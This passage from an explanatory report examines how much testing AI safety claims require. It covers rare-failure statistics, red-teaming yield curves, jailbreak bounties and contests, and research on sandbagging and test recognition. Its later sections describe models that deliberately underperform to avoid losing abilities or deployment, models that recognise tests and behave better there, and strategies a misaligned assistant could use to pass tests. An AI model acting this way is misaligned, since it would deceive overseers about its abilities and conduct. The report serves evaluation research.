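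*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combined the same branch of statistics with a way of estimating each question's risk that needs less computation, and reports that this combination could model the risk from unseen questions. But its 7,725 questions consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, split at random between test and deployment. Most requests therefore probably appeared in both sets, which makes the forecast easier than it would be for new kinds of request.

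Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned models so that the straight line fitted better, which cut the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. In a version without safeguards, training made the forecast more accurate by making the model riskier, and the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on frontier models.

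### Estimating small probabilities directly

Other researchers try to calculate the small probability itself. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an early attempt to do this for language models, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked at single tokens that very small models produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true rates, but allowed each method they tested only about 65,000.

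Their best methods used importance sampling. Testers choose inputs that make the failure more likely, then give each failure less weight the more they oversampled its input. For example, if they sample a type of prompt 1,000 times as often as users send it, each failure on such a prompt counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method depends on finding some failures, so it overlaps with red-teaming.

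Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no failures. They split the model's final internal state into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined the parts from 65,000 real runs into about 4 billion artificial states. This method beat plain random sampling but did worse than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the two parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and finds that the resulting errors mainly make rare events look more common than they are.

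A more recent method works on commercial models whose internals testers cannot see. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. They run random prompts and keep the fraction with the most severe results. They then make small changes to those prompts, keep only the variants whose results are at least as severe, and repeat the process. If each round keeps a tenth, six rounds reach events with a probability of one in a million.

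Under the rule of three, a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many trials, but this method needs only one more round. If each round took 500 runs, reaching one in a million would take 3,000 runs instead of 3 million, and one in 10 million would take 3,500. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 runs for some estimates, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The saving depends on the kind of failure. Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long output on those two models, a failure that ranges from mild to severe. A model that behaves perfectly until it takes one catastrophic action would give the method no intermediate steps to follow. The prompts also came from a mathematical procedure for picking tokens, not from users, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The results are better suited to comparing models than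 to supporting a claim of fewer than one failure per million conversations.

### How much prior evidence can replace

The rule of three uses no prior knowledge about the model being tested. A Bayesian would object that developers already know a good deal, including how earlier models behaved and how the safeguards work, and that this knowledge should reduce the number of trials needed.

In the simplest version, the prior evidence is worth a certain number of failure-free trials, n₀, and the testers need only the remainder:

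n ≈ 3/p − n₀

If the prior evidence is worth 2.9 million trials, excluding a failure rate of one in a million takes only about 100,000 more. But anyone who accepts that prior is already 94.5% sure the model meets the limit, and the 100,000 trials raise their confidence to 95%. Almost all the support for the claim comes from the prior, so an outsider who doubts the prior has little reason to accept the claim.

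A different prior can make the trials more informative. Suppose experts are 80% sure that a safeguard never fails, and believe that otherwise it fails once in 1,000 uses. About 1,560 trials without a failure would then make them 95% sure that it never fails. If they believe a flawed safeguard would fail only twice in a million uses, they would need about 780,000 trials. A short test is therefore enough only if they believe that a flawed safeguard would fail relatively often, and a short test cannot check that belief.

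Records from earlier models provide some evidence of how often a new model will misbehave. In OpenAI's study, the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall as a simulation of its deployment. But the same assumption would have missed calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1, because no earlier model had done it.

A clean test record gives surprisingly little assurance when testers have almost no prior knowledge of the failure rate. If they start by treating all small failure rates as equally likely, then after n clean trials the chance of no failure in the next U uses is about n/(n + U). A million clean trials give even odds of getting through another million uses without a failure, and about a 0.1% chance of getting through a billion. To be more confident, a developer needs prior evidence that failures are rare, and needs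 more of it as use and potential harm grow. If the tolerated failure rate falls tenfold, the evidence must be equivalent to ten times as many clean trials. But a clean record from earlier models used as chatbots is weaker evidence about a successor that can run code and spend money.

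## Red-teaming: how the rate of new findings falls

Random trials measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, but a safeguard claim also has to hold against attackers who deliberately look for failures. Developers can decide when to stop red-teaming by using a yield curve, which plots distinct failures found against the effort spent looking.

Yield curves flatten because testers find the common failures first, as with the software faults that Littlewood and Strigini studied. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that turns up once in 100 attempts takes about 300 attempts to find with 95% confidence, and one that turns up once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. In general, if kind i turns up with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the expected number of kinds found in n attempts is

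D(n) = sum over all kinds of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

Each term rises towards 1, quickly for common kinds and slowly for rare ones.

### The chance of a new finding

The slope of the curve is the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers can estimate it without knowing any of the probabilities:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of attempts

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of attempts. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published it in 1953, drawing on his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. If a red team has made 2,000 attempts and seen 12 kinds of failure exactly once, the chance is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. At that rate, the team would need about 167 more attempts, on average, to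 find a new kind.

The estimate works because the chance of finding a new kind can be calculated from the expected number of kinds seen exactly once. Kind i first appears on attempt n + 1 with probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n, because it must be absent from the first n attempts and then appear. The probability of seeing it exactly once in n + 1 attempts is n + 1 times as large, because the single appearance can fall on any of them. Dividing the expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 attempts by n + 1 therefore gives exactly the chance that attempt n + 1 finds a new kind. *Forking* (2026) sets out this identity. Testers who have made only n attempts divide by n, so they estimate the chance of a new kind on attempt n, not on attempt n + 1.

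Because only 12 kinds were seen exactly once, the estimate is uncertain. If that number varies like an ordinary random count, the 95% range for the chance of a new kind is roughly 0.3% to 1%. A team that had seen no kind exactly once would get an estimate of zero, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true chance after 2,000 attempts could still be about 0.15%.

The same record can be used to estimate roughly how many attempts further findings would take. Suppose the team has found 40 kinds in all and the yield curve grows as n^a. The slope is then a × 40/2,000, and setting it equal to 12/2,000 gives a = 0.3. Doubling the number of kinds from 40 to 80 would take about ten times as many attempts.

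These numbers depend on what the team counts as a kind. The estimate equals the overall success rate if every successful attack is its own kind, and soon falls to zero if all successes are grouped together. The team needs to settle the definition before seeing the results. The estimate also ignores severity, so the missing 0.6% could be trivial failures or catastrophic ones.

### The limits of a flat curve

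The Good–Turing estimate assumes that all attempts are independent draws from the same source, but red-teamers learn from each other and reuse attacks that worked. Reuse turns kinds of failure seen once into kinds seen several times, which lowers the estimate even if new kinds are as easy to find as before. The curve may also flatten only because these testers have run out of ideas. Where several teams take part, organisers can calculate the estimate for each one, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) does for separate sources of discoveries. Otherwise, a flat total could hide one small team that is still finding new failures.

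A test by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, shows how much red-teaming results depend on the search method. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a subject. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on four models, and 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subjects. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the guided ones met that standard. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% and 46% did. The experts mostly exploited the same weak subjects that random search had exposed. Random search therefore showed fairly well where the weaknesses were, but it greatly understated how easily a skilled attacker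 could use them.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures among randomly chosen combinations are consistent with up to 0.3% of all combinations working. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work. They also did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and four outside organisations attacked the model for over a month. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). AISI had inside information about the safeguards that real attackers would lack. OpenAI worked to fix the specific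 jailbreaks AISI reported before launch. Fixing known failures makes a model safer but gives little indication of how many unknown ones remain, and AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

### Expert hours to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public record of how much work it takes to break safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

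The 40-fold increase partly reflects a publicly known weakness in the earlier model, which testers found and applied in 10 minutes. They spent the 7 hours developing a new attack on the later model. The earlier model might have taken longer if its weakness had not been public. Both figures also come from single tests by a very experienced team, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

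Expert hours have not kept rising at that pace in every subject. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. Cybersecurity and biology have different safeguards, so the six hours and the earlier seven do not form a trend. Expert hours also leave out computing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using its own software to send a model thousands of automated prompts. If better software lets an expert do twice as much in an hour, a safeguard can become twice as hard to break without any change in the hours recorded.

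### Bounties and public contests

Bounty programmes pay outsiders to find failures, which brings in more people than a developer could employ. Anthropic ran one on the bounty platform HackerOne to test filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

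Anthropic later used a similar method to compare four versions of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Filters | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
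| Redesigned | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The production version has the lowest rate, but one finding is weak evidence. If it were no better than the earlier generation, testers would have had about a 15% chance of finding at most one vulnerability. The evidence for the newer designs as a group is stronger, since they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. The comparison is still rough because the filters protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the bounty's terms and questions.

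Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that worked on all eight questions. If the rate of discovery is steady, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 580 hours on the average time these testers would need to find one. Better attackers might need less. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

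Public contests are larger still. Gray Swan, an AI testing company, pays people to attack models whose names it hides. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes, along with safety reports on 78 models. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a spring 2025 contest with AISI made 1.8 million attempts and broke models about 62,000 times, for $171,800 in prizes. That is less than $3 per break, though prizes are a poor measure of cost because they don't reflect the time of everyone who took part. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 contest in October 2026, the company's largest prize pool so far.

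In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people broke a model. If Gray Swan had recruited only the other 3,329, the yield curve would have been flat at zero, even though the models would have been just as vulnerable.

The break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 230 attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra and after about 6 on Nemotron. One break in a contest is a much smaller achievement than a universal jailbreak, so these counts are not comparable with AISI's hours.

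### Stronger safeguards or greater capability

If a new model takes more work to break, the cause may be better safeguards, greater capability or both. The distinction matters for the growth exponent. If capability alone made models harder to break, red-teaming would automatically take more work with each generation. If safeguards are the cause, the amount of work depends on how much developers invest in them.

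AISI's evidence points mainly to safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, compares attacks on the same model. Finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's capability was the same in both cases, so the 30-fold difference must come from protections the developer had concentrated on biology.

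Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models in data from the 2025 contest, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 had none of the biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its developer does not improve the filters around it to match.

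A developer can also improve safeguards and capability in the same release. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase to new training techniques for robustness, but Astra is also more capable, and it is unclear from these figures alone how much each factor contributed.

### The gap between attacker and target

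AI models can also act as attackers, which lets researchers vary the attacker's ability as well as the target's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran more than 600 pairs of models against each other in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to attack, and gave them four methods that imitate human red-teamers. The 29 targets included models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each pair, they recorded the share of 50 harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded within 25 tries, using the best of the four methods.

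They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Stronger models were better attackers, and for most targets success depended on the gap between the two scores. Their median curve can be written as

odds of success ≈ 0.45 × (attacker's odds / target's odds)^1.73

where a model's odds are its right answers divided by its wrong ones on the test. A model that scores 80% has odds of 4, and one that scores 95% has odds of 19.

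| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 80% | 95% | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | 31% |

In the table, attacks succeed more often as attackers improve and less often as targets do. An attacker with a score of 62%, about the best in the study, succeeds on 9% of requests against a target that scores 80%. When an attacker as capable as the target becomes available, success against the same target rises to 31%. If a new target scores 95%, that attacker's success falls to 3%, until attackers catch up again.

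The growth exponent therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker improves along with the target. If the attacker never improves, its success rate, once low, is roughly inversely proportional to the target's odds raised to the power 1.73. If the work per finding is in turn inversely proportional to the success rate, red-teaming has an exponent of 1.73 on this scale. If the attacking models improve as fast as the targets, the predicted success rate stays the same and the exponent is 0. Testers who keep last year's tools would therefore see new findings slow down, and could mistake this for progress in safety when their tools had fallen behind.

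Panfilov and colleagues predict on this basis that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. They treat a human as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8%, but people learn, share discoveries and use better tools. AISI's successes in 2026 suggest that skilled teams with automated help can keep up for now. The four methods in the study cover only some of what people try. Four early Llama models from Meta were also much harder to break than predicted from their scores, probably because of heavy safety training.

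The study found a much closer link between capability and robustness than AISI did. One possible reason is that its targets ranged from small open models to frontier models, and the more capable ones may also have had better safety training. Another is that most of its attackers were weak models, while AISI's data came from people. AISI's data seem more relevant for judging how well a frontier model will withstand skilled human attackers.

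Testers have to keep up with attackers as well as with the model they are testing. Attackers can use any open model, and a stronger one improves their chances against systems already on the market. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears, which adds tests even if developers release nothing new.

### Whether harder to break means safer

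A safeguard that takes 40 times as much effort to break would reduce harm 40-fold if nothing else changed. In a simple model,

expected harm = (attackers' total effort / effort per break) × harm per break

Attackers' effort here means how much they can accomplish, so it rises when more people try or their tools improve. If it grows tenfold and each break does ten times as much damage, expected harm is 2.5 times as high as before, despite the 40-fold improvement.

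Both quantities are probably rising. Davies says that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such an advance can make a flat yield curve rise again. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

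A model can become harder to jailbreak and more dangerous at the same time, as GPT-6 Astra did. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If a successful jailbreak of Astra could do more than five times as much damage as one of Sol, the better refusals alone would not make up for it.

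The simple formula probably understates the danger from universal jailbreaks, because attackers can share them. Once someone publishes one, everyone else needs only minutes to use it, until the developer fixes it. But the formula also leaves out detection, which reduces the danger. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. At the contest's break rates, an attacker would have a 93% chance of breaking Nemotron before being banned, but only a 23% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra. A ban would be much less of a setback for an attacker who can easily open new accounts.

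Attackers can also switch to another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit cost $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, if one could be found for those two at all. For any harmful task that all four models can do, making the most resistant ones even more expensive to jailbreak would hardly hinder an attacker, who would use Grok.

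Strong safeguards matter most for abilities that only the best-defended models have. In that case, the safeguards give other people time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software, before weaker or unprotected models gain the same abilities. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading proprietary models.

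## Abilities and behaviour that a test fails to show

A clean test record supports a safety claim only if the model would act the same way outside the test. Its behaviour might differ for three reasons. Testers may have failed to bring out an ability, for instance because they wrote poor prompts or set a small token budget. The model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Or it may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

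More of the same testing reliably fixes only poor elicitation. Trying more prompts, tools and tokens shrinks the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. But a model that always sandbags on a subject will also fail any further questions about it, and a model that recognises one type of test will recognise more tests of that type.

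Sandbagging hides abilities, so it mainly undermines claims that a model can't do something, while test recognition changes behaviour and mainly undermines claims about how a model tends to act. A model that hides an ability only in tests does both, since it has to recognise the tests. Neither requires a conscious plan. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily cut emissions.

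### Abilities hidden behind a password

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need a model with a hidden ability that they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained strong models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They used the password to reveal the full ability, then checked how much of it they could recover without the password by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on a small set of examples.

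On programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches a model less than a full solution. Training on one type of problem also unlocked performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

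The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked models outperformed that weaker model but never reached their full ability, however many examples they received. This is a serious limit for the strongest models, because if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any person, nobody can write a good demonstration of it.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This usually recovered most of the ability, as long as the researchers could recognise good answers and had some passable examples to start from.

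### Models with a reason to underperform

A model can also sandbag without special training. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues told models to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and compared their scores with those under ordinary instructions. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), they found that frontier models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. A dishonest developer could therefore use a hidden instruction to make a dangerous model score low on such tests.

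But a model that obeys an instruction to fail has shown only that it can sandbag. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI, also describes an experiment with a less direct prompt. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

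OpenAI's o3 sometimes sandbagged even when it had not been assigned a goal. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as losing abilities and not being deployed. OpenAI reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that the released model sandbagged in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% late in an earlier stage of training. Testers can overcome sandbagging this irregular by running more trials. If attempts were independent, o3 would sandbag on two in a row only about 1.2% of the time, so testers could take the better result.

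More capable models seem to be better at sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how researchers measured models' normal scores on a general knowledge test, then told them to aim for particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these instructions. Llama-3-8B, a small model, sandbagged crudely by favouring one answer position, which testers can expose by shuffling the options.

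So far, models often write down what they are doing. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which used prompts designed to provoke sandbagging, 99.3% of the decisions to sandbag appeared in the model's written reasoning and caused its wrong answers. On programming tasks, models wrote that they intended to sandbag but still produced correct code. Reading the reasoning is an easy check, but it won't catch a model that has learned to underperform without writing about it.

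### An exercise in catching sandbaggers

AISI ran an exercise in 2025 to see whether testers could detect that harder kind of sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Two were sandbaggers locked with passwords. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, and Oak only on a hacking test. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

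A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. Its members read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes (simple classifiers) to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. The team classified only one model correctly, missing Cedar and wrongly identifying all three honest models as sandbaggers. Prompts were a poor guide because even unrelated ones sometimes raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

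The blue team then received 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct answer raised its scores so much that the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin flips. It ran out of time to train any model on the hacking test. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's score on that test by 35 percentage points. More hours would have helped, but only after the team had found a method that worked.

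Identifying a sandbagger is harder than recovering its ability. Training on one demonstration of the right task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but training also raised some honest models' scores, so a large gain did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for an inability claim, because the developer needs to know what the model can do after training, whatever the reason for its earlier low score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task as a precaution.

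The precaution has to cover each ability separately. Training Oak on other tasks did not unlock its hacking ability, and training meant to stop models refusing requests unlocked no hidden ability in either sandbagger. The work required therefore depends on how many kinds of task must be covered and how much effort one good demonstration of each takes. In the exercise, a stronger Claude model supplied the demonstrations, but no stronger model exists to do this for the strongest model in the world. At a time horizon of 40 hours, an expert would need a working week to produce each demonstration.

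Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. A later experiment supports this for reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow strategies for underperforming on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the abilities. The models resisted and kept their performance on other tasks. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the successes a model produces, so if every attempt fails equally, more rounds of training do not help.

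Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples quickly restored these abilities, and monitors that read the models' reasoning or actions could detect the resistance. Jang and colleagues also found that existing frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back if they knew enough about their training. The models could work out such a strategy but showed little tendency to act on it. The finding still matters because developers use reinforcement learning to look for dangerous abilities before release. If a model does not improve under that method alone, this is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

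Further training can show what a model is able to do, but it is of little use for testing claims about how the model tends to behave. The training may change that behaviour, so the testers would be measuring a different model from the one they plan to release.

### How often models recognise tests

A recent model can easily recognise a typical test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work from tests and real ChatGPT conversations, without telling it which were which. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The model recognised OpenAI's private tests almost as reliably as public ones, so keeping test questions secret did not prevent it from recognising them as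 tests.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of tests for scheming, 1.2% of tests for cheating and 0.018% of real conversations. The share of tests in which recognition could affect its behaviour is probably between the share it identifies in its reasoning and the share it can identify when asked.

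Training that makes a model more useful can also make it more likely to recognise tests. OpenAI reports that during one stretch of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage did not train it on alignment tests. Google DeepMind has argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming because it lacked either the necessary stealth or a sufficient understanding of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that developers want some of these abilities in their products and are actively building them. A safety claim that depends on a model lacking these abilities will need retesting with each new model.

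Researchers disagree about whether test recognition grows predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that recognition followed a power law across four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reported that this result typically relied on only one or two sizes per family, and found no simple law that held across families. A developer therefore can't use a model's size to forecast how many tests it will recognise.

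How models recognise tests also seems to change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models reacted to a prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation. Their largest models were still small by current standards, but if the pattern holds, tidying up a test's format will do less to disguise it as models grow.

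Models' ability to recognise tests can rise quickly between generations. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models in a few months. A laboratory called Neo Research had examined models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. In early December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

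*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a frontier model mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether it was misaligned, because the results would be unreliable.

### What a clean record proves about a strategic model

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple example to show how much depends on recognition. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that it plans to use 10,000 times. It begins with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant did so in 1% of all tasks, the chance that it would pass every test would be

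0.99^1000 ≈ 1/23,000

A clean record would therefore reduce the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

This result assumes that the assistant misbehaves at the same rate in tests and in real use. If it can always tell tests from real use, and its goals concern only real use, it can behave perfectly in every test and misbehave afterwards. The company's odds then stay even, however many tests it runs.

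Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can't distinguish tests from real use but can choose how often to misbehave. It gains nothing if it never misbehaves, but the tests will probably expose it if it misbehaves often. With N tests, its best rate is 1/(N + 1), or about one task in 1,000 here. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it would write insecure code about 10 times in 10,000 uses.

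Ten times as many tests would leave the chance of passing at about 37%, but an assistant that passed would misbehave only about once. More tests therefore reduce the harm even from a strategic model, provided it can't recognise them. To keep expected harm constant, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of uses, much as it does under the rule of three.

An assistant that can only sometimes tell real use from a test can be as much of a problem as one that always can. Suppose it is sometimes certain that it is in real use, perhaps because it sees something that testers could not have faked. It can misbehave only at those times and pass every test, however many are run. If it is instead sometimes certain that it is being tested, but never certain that it is in real use, it may misbehave whenever it sees no clear sign of a test. Testers then have a chance to catch it in their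 more convincing tests.

The first calculation can also show how recognition might affect the number of tests. This extension is an illustration and is not in the paper. Suppose a misaligned model recognises a share q of tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in 1% of the rest. Each test then has only a 0.01 × (1 − q) chance of catching it, so the same confidence requires

tests needed ≈ 1,000 / (1 − q)

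| Share of tests recognised, q | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 |
| 0.9 | about 10,000 |
| 0.99 | about 100,000 |
| 1 | no number is enough |

If each doubling of capability halved the share of tests that a model failed to recognise, the number of tests would also have to double, a growth exponent of 1. Nobody has established that recognition rises at this rate.

The measurements of GPT-5.2 show how uncertain q can be. The model says it is being tested in 26.8% of scheming tests, but it can identify 99.99% of them when asked. The company needs about 1,400 tests if the model recognises only the 26.8%, and about 10 million if it recognises the 99.99%.

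A company also has to allow for the possibility that q is 1. Suppose it thinks that a tenth of misaligned models would recognise every test. No number of clean tests could distinguish those models from aligned ones. If the company starts with even odds that its model is misaligned, clean tests can never bring that chance below about 9%, and only a different kind of evidence could reduce it further.

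### Better tests instead of more tests

Williams and colleagues replay real conversations with a new model, which produces tests that are much harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it labelled that way. In the illustration, a q of 5.1% requires about 1,050 clean tests.

A more realistic test can therefore be worth a much higher price. Suppose a crude test costs $1 per run and a model recognises it 99% of the time, while a realistic one costs $50 per run and the model recognises it 5% of the time. Getting 1,000 runs that the model doesn't recognise would cost about $100,000 with the crude test and $53,000 with the realistic one. The realistic test would be cheaper at any price below $95 per run.

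Agents are harder to test in this way because their work depends on files, websites and other software. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Without these aids, a GPT-5.4 judge shown a real and a simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

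However, the judge and the simulator were the same model, and a more capable model might notice flaws that both had missed. Kovařík and colleagues ask whether AI will improve faster at helping testers build more realistic tests or at spotting unrealistic ones, and nobody knows the answer. If testers fall behind, each generation of tests will take more work to build or provide weaker evidence.

The need for realism also limits which situations testers can use. Ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so a test that offers one is unusual, and a capable model may infer from this that it is probably being tested. Replayed conversations are best for measuring how often a model misbehaves in everyday use. They are less useful for predicting what it would do with a rare opportunity to cause great harm. Outside testers also usually lack access to a developer's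 private conversations.

### Looking inside the model

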